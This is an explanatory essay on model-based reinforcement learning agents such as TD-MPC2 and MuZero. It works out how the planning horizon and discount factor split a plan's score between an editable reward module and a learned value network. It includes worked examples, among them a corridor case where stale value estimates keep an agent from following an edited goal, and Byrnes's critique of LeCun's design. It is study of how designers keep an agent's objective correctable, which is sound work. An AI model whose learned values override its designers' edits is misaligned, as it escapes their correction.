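# Longer planning horizons as a way to keep a designated reward module in control, and what they cost

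## How an agent plans with a reward module, a world model and a value network

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers given at each step to measure how well it is doing at a task. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can compare several courses of action before taking any. Engineers use versions of this method for robots, simulated bodies and game-playing programs.

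A planning agent of this kind can judge a course of action in two ways. It can predict the coming states one by one and add up the rewards that a designated component, the reward module, gives them. It can also use a value network, a neural network that estimates all the reward still to come from a given state. Many such agents combine the two by adding up rewards over a rollout, a chain of predicted states, and using the value network to estimate the reward after it. The length of the rollout is the horizon, H.

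A larger H means a longer rollout, which gives the reward module more influence over which plan the agent chooses and the value network less. This matters to anyone who has put the agent's objective into the reward module and wants that module to stay in control. But longer rollouts take more computation, and errors build up because later predictions are made from earlier ones.

### The parts of a TD-MPC controller

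*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, a controller of this type for continuous control tasks, in which an action is a set of real numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) reworked it into an agent that handled 104 such tasks with one set of hyperparameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length text, describes TD-MPC2 as one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s. TD-MPC2 has five learned parts.

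| Part | What it computes | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, h | A compressed description z of the current observation (the latent state) | The errors of the world model, reward module and value network together |
| World model, d | The next latent state, from z and an action a | The encoding of the observation that actually came next |
| Reward module, R | The reward for taking action a in state z | Recorded rewards |
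| Value network, Q or V | The total discounted reward from z onward | Recorded rewards plus its own later estimates |
| Policy prior, p | Actions worth trying in z | The value network's estimates |

A replay buffer stores the agent's past experience for training. The training program samples a short sequence from it, encodes only the first observation, and runs the world model forward through the actions the agent took. At every step it compares the predicted latent state, reward and value with their targets and adjusts the networks. Later errors count for less; TD-MPC2 halves their weight with each step. The agent does not have to reconstruct the observations. Hansen and colleagues consider it wasteful to predict all the details of an image, such as shading, when most of them are irrelevant to the task.

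The reward module and the value network learn mostly from predicted latent states rather than from encodings of real observations. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes both depend on the world model, because they learn to compensate where it makes large errors. Testing the reward module on real observations therefore covers only part of what it does inside a rollout.

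The value network learns differently from the rest, because nobody can record the thing that it estimates. Its target at step t is

r_t + γ Q̄(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1})).

r_t is a recorded reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The remainder is the network's estimate for the next state, assuming the agent takes the action suggested by the policy prior. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. Using the network's estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping. It makes learning fast, but it also lets a mistake about one state spread to the states that lead to it. TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random, to guard against bias. In the base version, which has about five million parameters, each value network is exactly as large as the reward module, and the five together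 hold about 59 per cent of the agent's parameters.

### The score of a plan

The planner compares candidate plans by one number each:

Q_H = Σ_{u=0}^{H−1} γ^u R(z_u, a_u) + γ^H V(z_H)

The plan is a sequence of actions a_0, a_1, …, a_{H−1}, where u counts steps into the future. The state z_0 encodes what the agent observes now, and the world model d predicts each later state from the previous state and action, z_{u+1} = d(z_u, a_u). R(z_u, a_u) is the reward module's output for a state and the action taken there. The factor γ^u gives less weight to later rewards; TD-MPC2 uses γ = 0.99 on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. V(z_H) is the value network's estimate of the total reward from the last predicted state onward, and γ^H discounts that estimate.

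Evers and colleagues write the score in this form. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 instead end it with Q(z_H, a_H), the value of taking action a_H in the last state, but this doesn't affect the argument. Both forms score a future in which the agent takes H planned actions and then follows its learned policy. Without the final term, the planner would ignore everything after step H and could drive a robot towards a wall just beyond that step.

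### One decision

When TD-MPC2 controls a simulated humanoid that has to run, it encodes the latest observation at each control step and draws 512 candidate plans, each three actions long (H = 3). The policy prior supplies 24 of them, and the rest come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the previous step's plan, shifted forward by one action. The world model rolls each candidate forward, and the formula gives it a score. The planner keeps the best 64, moves the distribution towards them and draws again, for eight rounds (six for simpler bodies). The eight rounds require about four thousand rollouts. The humanoid then carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from the new observation.

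The agent discards the rest of its plan because predictions go wrong. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot pushing a box to a target region among other objects. When the robot followed a precomputed plan to the end, the objects slid differently from the prediction and the robot missed the target. When it replanned after every action, it could correct for the slips. Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control, the MPC in TD-MPC.

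The sampling planners in this family differ mainly in how they use the scores. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws candidate plans from a bell curve for each action in the sequence, keeps the top few, fits new bell curves to those and repeats, so that the candidates close in on a good plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which TD-MPC uses, also weights the plans it keeps: a plan with score φ gets weight e^{τφ}, where τ sets how strongly the weighting favours the best plans, and the new mean is the weighted average. The TD-MPC agents also keep the spread above a minimum so that the search does not settle too early. Neither method needs derivatives or access to the networks' internals. Both search for the highest total score, regardless of which term of the formula it comes from.

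Monte Carlo tree search suits discrete actions, such as moves in a board game. It builds a tree of possible futures over many passes. Each pass starts from the present state and follows moves that have either scored well so far or had few trials, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search then typically takes an estimate from the value network and uses it to update the average for every move on the path. After many passes, the agent plays the move that the search has favoured. MuZero, a DeepMind program, runs such a search inside a learned world model. A tree has no single horizon H, since some branches run deep and others stop after a move or two, with a value estimate at the end of each. The method fits poorly with bodies with dozens of joints, because dividing the joint forces into discrete choices creates a huge number of combinations.

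### Why a designer would want the reward module to decide

The reward module scores a single moment, so a designer can pick a state, look at the score, and judge whether it is right. If it is wrong, the designer can change the module, and the next plan will reflect the change. The module can be ordinary code that people read line by line. In TD-MPC2 it is a neural network fitted to recorded rewards, so people mostly check it by testing it on many examples, but each test still has a definite answer.

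A value estimate is much harder to check. It summarizes the rewards of an entire future under a particular policy, and the only direct test is to run that policy many times. It also goes out of date when the reward module changes. If the designer adds a penalty to keep the humanoid off a strip of floor, plans that reach the strip within H steps score lower immediately. Past step H, however, the value network still reflects the old rewards until the agent has retrained on the new ones.

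A value network can also be unreliable for actions the agent has never tried. Bejjani and colleagues trained theirs on example plans and found that it could give arbitrary values to actions absent from those plans, sometimes higher than the values it gave to actions in them. They had to lower the values of untried actions by hand, in effect treating each one as a mistake that takes a few extra moves to repair. Even with this correction, a robot that took the action with the highest value succeeded much less often than one that looked a few steps ahead first.

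Planning makes such errors worse because a planner searches for plans with high scores, and an overestimate raises a plan's score. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.99 and H is 3. Plan A earns a reward of 1 at each step and ends in a state that the value network values at 60. Plan B earns no reward and ends in a state valued at 64. Plan A scores 2.97 + 58.2 = 61.2 and plan B scores 62.1, so the agent takes plan B. If both final states are truly worth 60, the agent has chosen the worse plan even though the reward module made no mistake. Evers and colleagues say they changed the planner because planning exploits errors in both the value network and the world model in this way.

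The world model can also become inaccurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if a model is trained only on value targets, nothing keeps it accurate once the policy moves away from the behaviour in the training data. TD-MPC2 is partly protected because its world model is also trained to match the encodings of real observations.

Hansen and colleagues include the value network deliberately. In their account of the running humanoid, short-range planning handles accurate joint movement, while long-term value estimates can guide the higher-level objective, such as the direction of running. This is a sensible way to build a runner, but it is awkward for a designer who wants the reward module to control where the agent is heading.

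### LeCun's intrinsic cost and Byrnes's objection

The best-known proposal to separate a fixed objective from a learned forecast of it is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022). It describes an agent that minimises cost, which is equivalent to maximising reward with the sign reversed. The agent's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes the agent's immediate "discomfort"; Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. The other part, a trainable critic, is a value network that learns from stored pairs of states and later costs to predict the future intrinsic cost.

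LeCun's longer position paper says the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. This is stricter than a designer who wants to correct the module would want, since it prevents repairs as well as drift. The critic, which is the learned half of the cost module, can still change when the intrinsic cost is frozen. LeCun's diagrams apply the whole cost module to every predicted state, so the critic may influence a plan well before its last step.

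Steve Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied to the position paper with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that two parts of the design have to generalise to unfamiliar situations. If the intrinsic cost contains a classifier that people trained on labelled examples, say of human joy, the classifier has to judge scenes unlike any of the examples. The critic has to judge plans unlike anything in the agent's past. An agent that can invent new technology has a vast range of plans to choose from, and its search will find whichever odd plan the critic mistakenly gives a very low cost.

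Byrnes also concludes that an agent that uses a learned value function to judge the futures it imagines is planning to maximise that function, whatever reward originally trained it. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, though that reading is open to dispute. He expects advanced systems to plan this way because their plans will often be abstract. A learned value function can directly evaluate an idea such as "try to invent a new kind of microscope", which an external reward function can't score.

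The distinction would stop mattering if long enough training made the value function converge on the true sum of rewards. Byrnes argues that whether it does depends on the setting, and that nobody can count on convergence in a changing world with far too many actions to explore, some of them irreversible. That seems right, and the stale penalty on the humanoid's strip of floor is a small example.

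His conclusion holds in full for an agent that uses only a value function. Bejjani and colleagues explain that behaviour depends entirely on the value function at a horizon of zero and not at all on it at an infinite horizon. TD-MPC2 lies between these extremes and maximises the sum of the rewards predicted up to the horizon H and a value term, γ^H V(z_H). The objection applies to the value term, which shrinks as H grows. The microscope is a harder case, because a longer rollout helps only if it reaches states that the reward module can score, and it is unclear how a vague idea for an invention would lead to such states. A longer horizon also doesn't fix the problem with the labelled examples, which lies in the reward module itself.

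### Planning at the time of action and rollouts in training

All of this assumes decision-time planning, in which the agent plans each time it acts. Many agents use a world model only in training. DreamerV3, for instance, trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then acts on that policy without planning. Hansen and colleagues argue that both approaches have drawbacks, because planning over long horizons takes a lot of computation and a policy that learns from generated rollouts tends to absorb the model's biases.

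The reward module has much more direct control over a decision-time planner than over a policy. The planner queries the module before every action, so an edit to the module affects the next action. A policy is an amortized estimate, meaning that its output replaces a computation the agent would otherwise repeat at every decision. Its weights encode the results of earlier queries, so it needs new training before the edit changes its behaviour. LeCun proposes slow planning for new situations and a fast policy that learns to copy the planner's results. TD-MPC can also run on its policy prior alone, though it generally performs worse that way.

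The agents in this family that plan at decision time look only a few steps ahead. TD-MPC uses a horizon of 5, but starts training at 1 because an untrained world model would give the planner bad predictions. TD-MPC2 uses 3. Evers and colleagues doubled that to 6, along with several other changes, and report better results from the combination. At these horizons, the value network's estimate at the end of the plan still covers nearly all of the future. How far can a designer raise H, and how much does each added step increase computation and reduce accuracy?

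## The share of a decision that the reward module settles at each horizon

A simple case shows how slowly control passes from the value network to the reward module as H grows. Suppose the agent earns the same reward r at every step forever, and the world model and value network are both exact. The rewards in the rollout add up to

r + γr + … + γ^{H−1} r = r (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ).

The last state of the rollout is worth r / (1 − γ), and the planner multiplies that by γ^H. Together the two terms come to r / (1 − γ) at any horizon, so the fraction that comes from the reward module is

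reward share = 1 − γ^H.

With a planning horizon of H steps and a discount factor of γ, the reward module supplies 1 − γ^H of the decision and the value network supplies the remaining γ^H. The size of the reward cancels out, so these shares depend only on H and γ.

| Horizon H | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
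| 15 | 53.7% | 14.0% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95.1% | 77.8% | 59.4% |
| Steps for a half share | 14 | 69 | 138 | 231 |

The last row comes from setting γ^H to one half, which gives H = ln 0.5 / ln γ. When γ is close to 1, this half-share horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − γ), so it doubles when a designer halves 1 − γ. Each added step raises the share by less than the one before. Going from H to H + 1 adds γ^H (1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is one percentage point for the first step and 0.37 of a point for the 101st.

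A designer could raise the share without any extra planning by lowering γ, but most of the apparent gain in control would be illusory. The reward module would supply more of the score because the score would give less weight to later rewards. A reward 50 steps away carries 8 per cent of its full weight at γ = 0.95, against 61 per cent at γ = 0.99.

### Horizons in published agents

For TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues set the discount factor to γ = 1 − 5/T, where T is the number of decisions in an episode, and keep it between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode in the DeepMind Control Suite has 500 decisions, which gives 0.99. Episodes in their other three task collections have 100, which gives 0.95. Under this rule, the half-share horizon is always about 14 per cent of an episode. The agent plans three steps ahead in every case.

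Two other well-known agents use a higher discount factor, γ = 0.997. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) used it for MuZero on Atari games, and trained the agent by running its world model forward five steps at a time. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used it for DreamerV3, whose imagined rollouts contain 16 states, so 15 rewards come before the final value estimate.

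| Agent and use of the rollout | γ | H | Reward share | Half-share horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, planning on the Control Suite | 0.99 | 3 | 3.0% | 69 |
| TD-MPC2, planning on the other collections | 0.95 | 3 | 14.3% | 14 |
| MuZero, training sequences in Atari | 0.997 | 5 | 1.5% | 231 |
| DreamerV3, imagined rollouts in training | 0.997 | 15 | 4.4% | 231 |

These figures treat each rollout as a simple sum of rewards plus one value estimate at the end. Only the TD-MPC2 rows describe plans that an agent scores before acting. DreamerV3 acts on its policy alone, and MuZero's search can go deeper than its training sequences. In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per search and each adds one state to the tree, so no branch can be longer than 50 steps, and even at that length the reward share would be only 13.9 per cent.

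Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) used much longer rollouts in training. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, they trained agents from fixed datasets with rollouts that routinely ran for 64 to 512 steps, which would correspond to reward shares of 47 and 99 per cent at γ = 0.99. Their reason was much the same as the designer's here. They expected the predicted rewards to be less biased than the value estimate, which a longer rollout discounts more heavily. Their versions with short rollouts failed because the value estimates became far too high.

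### Why the share of the score is not the share of the decision

A planner only compares plans, so anything two plans have in common does not affect the choice between them. Suppose a humanoid earns a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, and two candidate plans both keep it upright for 300 steps. The reward share is 95 per cent at γ = 0.99, but the rewards are identical and cancel out, so the value network alone determines which plan the planner chooses.

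The share can also be misleading in the other direction. Adding 1,000 to every value estimate would reduce the reward share almost to zero, but the agent would behave exactly as before because every plan of the same length would gain the same amount.

What matters is whether an error in the value network can change the order of two plans. Let e(z) be the network's estimate for state z minus the true value. Suppose that plan A truly scores higher than plan B by an amount G, and that the plans end in states z_A and z_B. If the reward module and world model are exact, the planner calculates a gap of

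G + γ^H [e(z_A) − e(z_B)].

It therefore ranks plan B first when

γ^H [e(z_B) − e(z_A)] > G.

An error that raises both estimates equally does not change the order of the plans. In the earlier example with H = 3, the true gap was 2.97. Overestimating the value of plan B's final state by 4 added 3.88 after discounting, which was enough to reverse the order. An overestimate of 3 would have added 2.91 and left the order unchanged.

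If no value estimate is wrong by more than ε, two errors differ by at most 2ε, so the planner ranks the plans correctly whenever the gap G is greater than 2γ^H ε. At γ = 0.99, the half-share horizon is 69 steps, and with the gap held fixed, each additional 69 steps doubles the error needed to reverse the ranking.

Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, similarly divide a planner's shortfall into the reward lost within the rollout and the loss after it, which is multiplied by γ^H. Their bound on the later loss includes the same 2ε. The bound also contains a term at least as large as any possible difference between two values, so it identifies the sources of loss but doesn't usefully limit their size.

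Even at a very long horizon, value errors can reverse a close decision. Suppose two plans differ by only 0.01, perhaps because one places a foot slightly better. At H = 3, a difference of just over 0.01 between their value errors is enough to reverse the decision. At H = 300, it takes about 0.2, which is still tiny for a value network whose estimates are around 100, as they would be for a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99. A 95 per cent reward share therefore gives the module firm control when plans differ widely, but much less when they are close.

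### An edited goal in a corridor

The condition matters most when a designer changes the goal and the value network still reflects the old one. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten steps from an exit at each end. At each step it can move left, move right or wait. Entering the left exit originally gives a reward of 4, and entering the right exit gives 2. Either exit ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. The designer then cuts the left exit's reward to 1 in the reward module. The world model is exact and γ is 0.99, but nobody retrains the value network, so its estimates are still based on a reward of 4 for the left exit.

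The agent should now go right. A horizon of 10 may not be enough for this, even though the rollouts then reach both exits and the reward module can score them. Walking straight to the left exit would score γ^9 = 0.91, and walking straight to the right exit would score 2γ^9 = 1.83.

But the planner also considers other plans, including one in which the agent walks up to the left exit and stops beside it. The rollout ends there, and the value network still estimates 4 for that square, so the plan scores 4γ^H. At H = 10 that is 3.62, about twice the score for the right exit. The edited reward isn't counted because the agent doesn't go through the exit.

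| Horizon | Plan with the highest score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Walk left | 4γ^9 = 3.65 |
| 10 to 77 | End beside the left exit without entering | 4γ^H, falling from 3.62 to 1.84 |
| 78 or more | Walk to the right exit | 2γ^9 = 1.83 |

The chosen action changes to the right one at H = 78, when 4γ^H drops below 2γ^9. That is nine steps plus the half-share horizon of 69. The same calculation gives 23 steps at γ = 0.95 and 240 at γ = 0.997. The required horizon grows only logarithmically with the error in the value network. If the left exit had originally paid 40, the agent would need a horizon of 308.

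With a planning horizon between 10 and 77 steps, the agent does worse than if it had followed its old habit. It replans after every action, and each new plan again ends beside the left exit, so it can stay in the corridor indefinitely and get no reward. Walking through the left exit would at least have given it a reward of 1.

The rewards in this example come from an experiment in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), where Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw similar behaviour. They trained agents on a grid with one goal worth 4 and another worth 2, then cut the first reward to 1 and gave the agents new experience only in a small area around that goal. Three simple agents with learned models had performed about equally well before the change, but only one switched to the other goal afterwards. That agent used its model to recalculate the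 values of states chosen at random from the whole grid.

One of the agents that failed had updated only the value of its current state. It mostly moved back and forth between the goals and earned nothing. It did worse than Sarsa(λ), which has no world model but kept walking to the devalued goal and collecting the reward of 1. These agents had to discover the new reward through experience, whereas a designer can edit a module directly. But old values outside the changed area cause trouble in both cases. The successful agent's results suggest that using the world model to refresh values across the whole state space after an edit could fix this.

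The problem also affects stronger agents. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero after a local change in reward on Mountain Car, a simple task where a car must climb out of a valley. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa(λ) but still did much worse than an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues think one reason is that MuZero calculates new value targets only for states it has visited.

Lu and colleagues lengthen the horizon when the value networks seem unreliable, either because they disagree with one another or because their estimates don't match the result of rolling further ahead. They report that when the world changes, the mismatch rises but the disagreement does not. This makes sense, because networks trained on the same old goal can all be wrong in the same way.

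They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot whose target speed changed without warning. TD3, which learns a policy and value networks and does not plan when it acts, averaged 0.23 reward per step when the world stayed the same and −2.42 when the target kept changing. The adaptive planner averaged 0.12 and 0.48 in the same two conditions, but it had an exact world model, so the test favoured planning. The method can also miss an edited reward. In the corridor, plans shorter than ten steps would reveal no mismatch, because the old value estimates are all consistent with each other until a rollout reaches the edited reward.

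### Scores that average over several depths

Some planners don't wait until step H to use the value network. Evers and colleagues score each plan by calculating the result at every depth from 1 to H and taking the mean:

(1/H) Σ_{h=1}^{H} Q_h.

Q_h adds the first h rewards and then uses the value network. This is meant to favour plans that remain good if the agent switches to its learned policy partway through, over plans whose value becomes high only at the end.

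The mean also gives influence back to the value network. The first reward appears in all H scores, but the last appears in only one, so the reward at step u has its usual weight multiplied by (H − u)/H. For constant reward, the share becomes

1 − γ(1 − γ^H) / [H(1 − γ)].

At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the reward module's share is 5.3 per cent with the mean over H depths, against 9.6 per cent with the plain score. At short horizons, the mean gives about the same share as a plain rollout of (H + 1)/2 steps. Evers and colleagues doubled the horizon from 3 to 6, which at this discount factor would have raised the share from 3.0 to 5.9 per cent with the plain score, but raises it only to 3.4 per cent with the mean.

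The difference remains large at long horizons. The reward module reaches a half share at 158 steps under the mean, compared with 69 under the plain score. In the corridor, the agent would need a horizon of 170 to go to the right exit, up from 78. Averaging may help a planner cope with errors in its estimates, but it makes it harder for a designer to change the agent's behavior by editing the reward module.

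MuZero's tree search does something similar, because the average it keeps for each move includes estimates made when the tree was still shallow. If all 50 simulations in an Atari search extended a single line of play, the reward share for constant reward would be 13.9 per cent in the deepest estimate and 7.3 per cent in the average for the first move.

DreamerV3 trains its value network on another kind of average, called a λ-return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule as

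V_t^λ = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(z_{t+1}) + λV_{t+1}^λ].

At each step, the calculation takes a fraction 1 − λ of the future from the value network and the remaining λ from further along the rollout. At the end of the rollout it uses the value network alone. Expanding the rule shows the weight of each part:

- The reward u steps ahead has weight (γλ)^u.
- The value estimate at an earlier depth h has weight (1 − λ)λ^{h−1}γ^h.
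- The final value estimate has weight λ^{H−1}γ^H.

For constant reward, the reward share is therefore

(1 − γ)[1 − (γλ)^H] / (1 − γλ).

Hafner and colleagues use λ = 0.95. With γ = 0.997 and 15 rewards, the reward share is 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for a plain rollout. Because (γλ)^H approaches zero as H grows, the share cannot exceed 5.7 per cent at these values of λ and γ, however long the rollout is.

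At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the reward module's share of the score can't exceed 16.8 per cent, about what it reaches in a plain score after 18 steps. Raising its share to at least half would require a λ of about 0.99 as well as a longer rollout. These shares apply to a single training target. The value network learns from many targets, so over time its estimates can come to reflect rewards from far beyond one rollout.

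### When rewards are rare

The constant-reward formula overstates the reward module's influence in tasks where most steps earn nothing. If no candidate plan reaches a reward within H steps, the module's total is zero for all of them, and each plan scores γ^H V(z_H). Since γ^H is the same for every plan, the value network alone determines their order. Extending the horizon from 3 to 50 steps changes which states the network evaluates, but the reward module still has no effect on the decision if no plan reaches a reward within those 50 steps.

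In the Control Suite task Reacher, for example, a two-part arm earns 1 at each step when its tip is on a target and 0 otherwise. TD-MPC2 looks three decisions ahead, which covers six of the 1,000 simulator steps in an episode. Until the tip is within six steps of the target, the reward module doesn't help the planner choose which way to move. A learned module may not output exactly zero for every state, but any differences between its predictions for these plans are small errors. Hansen and colleagues classify 10 of their 39 Control Suite tasks as having sparse rewards.

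An edit to the reward can be sparse even if the original reward is not. The running humanoid earns reward at every step, so the reward share might be 40 per cent at H = 50, but the penalty for stepping on a strip of floor would still contribute nothing when the strip was 60 steps away. A designer could add smaller penalties for approaching the strip so that the module could distinguish between plans earlier, but these would also change the objective and could keep the humanoid away from places where it was supposed to run.

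Board games are an extreme case because the only reward is the result at the end. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the rules built in, so when its search reached a finished game, it used the actual result instead of the value network's estimate. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed this from MuZero. Its search always uses the network's estimate, even when a line of play continues past the end of the game. They also did not train its reward predictions for board games. Every score MuZero compares in chess therefore comes from the value network, however deep it searches.

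## Learned parts that still steer a long-horizon planner

With constant reward and γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of a plan's score comes from the reward module at a horizon of 300 steps. But the module can only score plans that the planner considers, based on states that the world model predicts. Learned networks influence both which plans are considered and which states are predicted. A longer rollout leaves most of this influence in place and probably strengthens some of it.

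### The policy prior and the plans a search considers

The policy prior in TD-MPC2 affects which good plans the planner finds, even though it proposes only 24 of the 512 candidates and a proposal survives only if it scores well. Finding good plans gets harder as H grows. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, ran TD-MPC2 on a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions. A three-step plan for that body is a list of 183 numbers. At 69 steps, the half-share horizon for γ = 0.99, it is 4,209 numbers. About five hundred random draws cover very little of a space that large, so the good candidates are more likely to come from the prior or from the previous plan. The prior learned its proposals from the value network, so that network's errors, which the factor γ^H shrinks in the score, can still affect the plan through the choice of candidates.

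The prior has a more explicit role in tree search. At each position, AlphaZero and MuZero follow the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value the search has found for move a, p(a) is the move's prior probability, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number of those that included the move. The constant c scales the second term, which is a bonus for moves with a high prior probability and few simulations.

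Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that this rule approximately solves another problem. The fraction of visits that each move receives comes close to the probabilities y(a) that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p, y), where λ = c√N / (A + N).

A is the number of available moves, and KL(p, y) measures how far y departs from the prior. The search therefore maximises value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives the weight of the penalty as C/√N, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations.

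The solution is y(a) = λp(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the prior gives one move 99 per cent and the only alternative 1 per cent, and the search finds that the alternative is better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With c fixed at 1.25, the alternative gets about 2 per cent of the probability after 50 simulations, half after around 600, and 57 per cent after 800. If it were better by only 0.01, it would need about 60,000 simulations to reach half. A designer who has just edited the reward module faces this delay, because the prior still favours moves that scored well under the old reward.

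With very few simulations, the search may not try the new best move. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. Every such search leaves some actions untried, and the prior strongly influences which ones.

The constant c sets how closely the search follows the prior. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) explains that a very large c reproduces the prior, and a c near zero picks the move with the highest search value. That paper aims for human-like play, so it keeps a strong pull towards a prior learned from human games. A designer who wants to remove the prior's influence can't simply set c to zero, because the same term makes the search try new moves. Giving every move the same prior probability is a cleaner way to remove that influence.

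He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tried this with trained MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the learned model, up to a planning horizon of 16 steps for the pole, 128 for the spacecraft and 32 for Breakout. Every score then came from predicted rewards, which is close to what a designer would want from a very long horizon. The search worked to some extent on the pole, but much less well than the same search in the true simulator. It failed completely on the other two tasks.

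They attribute this to the learned model being accurate mainly for actions the agent usually takes. The less likely an action sequence was under the agent's policy, the larger the error in its predicted rewards. The prior keeps the search among familiar actions, and without it the search reaches futures that the model predicts poorly. The test was severe because training had unrolled the models for only five or ten steps. A model trained on longer rollouts with more varied actions might do better, but the agent would have to collect that experience by taking actions it rates as poor.

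Grill and colleagues offer a partial remedy that takes less computation. After a search finds a promising line, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. Their variant calculates y directly from the latest search values and uses it to choose the action. The prior still influences that choice, but a newly discovered reward can change it immediately.

### The value network and the branches a tree extends

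A planner with fixed-length rollouts adds up all H rewards for each candidate before comparing the candidates. A tree search uses the value network much earlier, to choose which moves to explore. If the network's first estimate for a move is low, the search returns to that move less often and may miss rewards several moves further down that branch that would show the estimate was wrong.

More search corrects this slowly. Suppose the main line has a prior probability of 90 per cent and the neglected move 10 per cent, and network errors make the neglected move look worse by 0.5. With c at 1.25, the selection rule sends about 6 of the first 1,000 simulations down the neglected branch, and about 250 of the first million. A thousandfold increase in search gives the branch only about forty times as many visits, and the mistake is corrected only if those visits uncover it.

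He and colleagues also tested a search that kept the prior but replaced the value network with random rollouts at the leaves. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, this search beat the prior alone once it had enough simulations, but the improvement was much smaller than with the true simulator. In Breakout, it never beat the prior. A planner can therefore search without the value network, but it may lose most of the benefit of searching unless its world model is very good.

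A designer could instead make the search extend every branch equally, but with four actions and a depth of 20, that means searching about a trillion lines of play. Reserving a fixed fraction of simulations for random branches would be feasible and would limit how completely the network can exclude a line, but it would make the search shallower everywhere else.

### What the latent state leaves out

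The reward module reads the latent state z, so it can't respond to anything that z omits. MuZero's training gives its world model no reason to record details that don't help predict rewards, values or the search's choice of moves. TD-MPC2 also requires each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation. An encoder can meet that requirement and still ignore a detail, because a detail missing from both the prediction and the encoding causes no error.

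An edit to the reward module may fail if the encoder doesn't record what the new reward depends on. For example, the edit might add a penalty for stepping on a strip of floor. If the strip never affected the old rewards, the encoder may not record where it is, and a humanoid on the strip may have almost the same z as one beside it. No function of z could then penalise one and spare the other. A longer rollout wouldn't help, because the additional states would also lack the strip. Stopping the value network's errors from shaping the encoder would keep it from favouring information that helps the value network, but wouldn't restore the strip either.

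It is still unclear how often encoders lose something a designer later needs. They may retain a good deal by accident, especially when the observation is a short list of joint positions rather than an image. The obvious safeguard is to train the encoder so that another network can reconstruct the observation from z. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) added this requirement to MuZero. The model became slightly more accurate, and the agent's behaviour did not change in any important way. This is some evidence that the safeguard does little harm to performance, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have responded better to an edited reward.

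Reconstruction also requires larger networks, because they must reproduce details that will never matter. Smaller networks are enough if z is trained to predict a chosen list of quantities, such as the position of each foot. A later edit can then refer to those quantities, but this protects only the ones that somebody thought to list.

### A reward module fitted to the model's mistakes

Because the reward module in MuZero or TD-MPC2 trains mainly on predicted latent states, it learns to correct for the world model's consistent errors. Suppose the world model always places the tip of a robot arm a centimetre short of where it will be. The module then learns to give full reward when the predicted tip is a centimetre short of the target. This is correct inside a rollout, but the module would also give full reward to a real arm that stopped a centimetre short. A designer who tests the module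 on real observations would find this fault, which does no harm in planning, and could overlook one that does. The agent built by Evers and colleagues has four learned world models and a single reward module, which has to compensate for the errors of all four.

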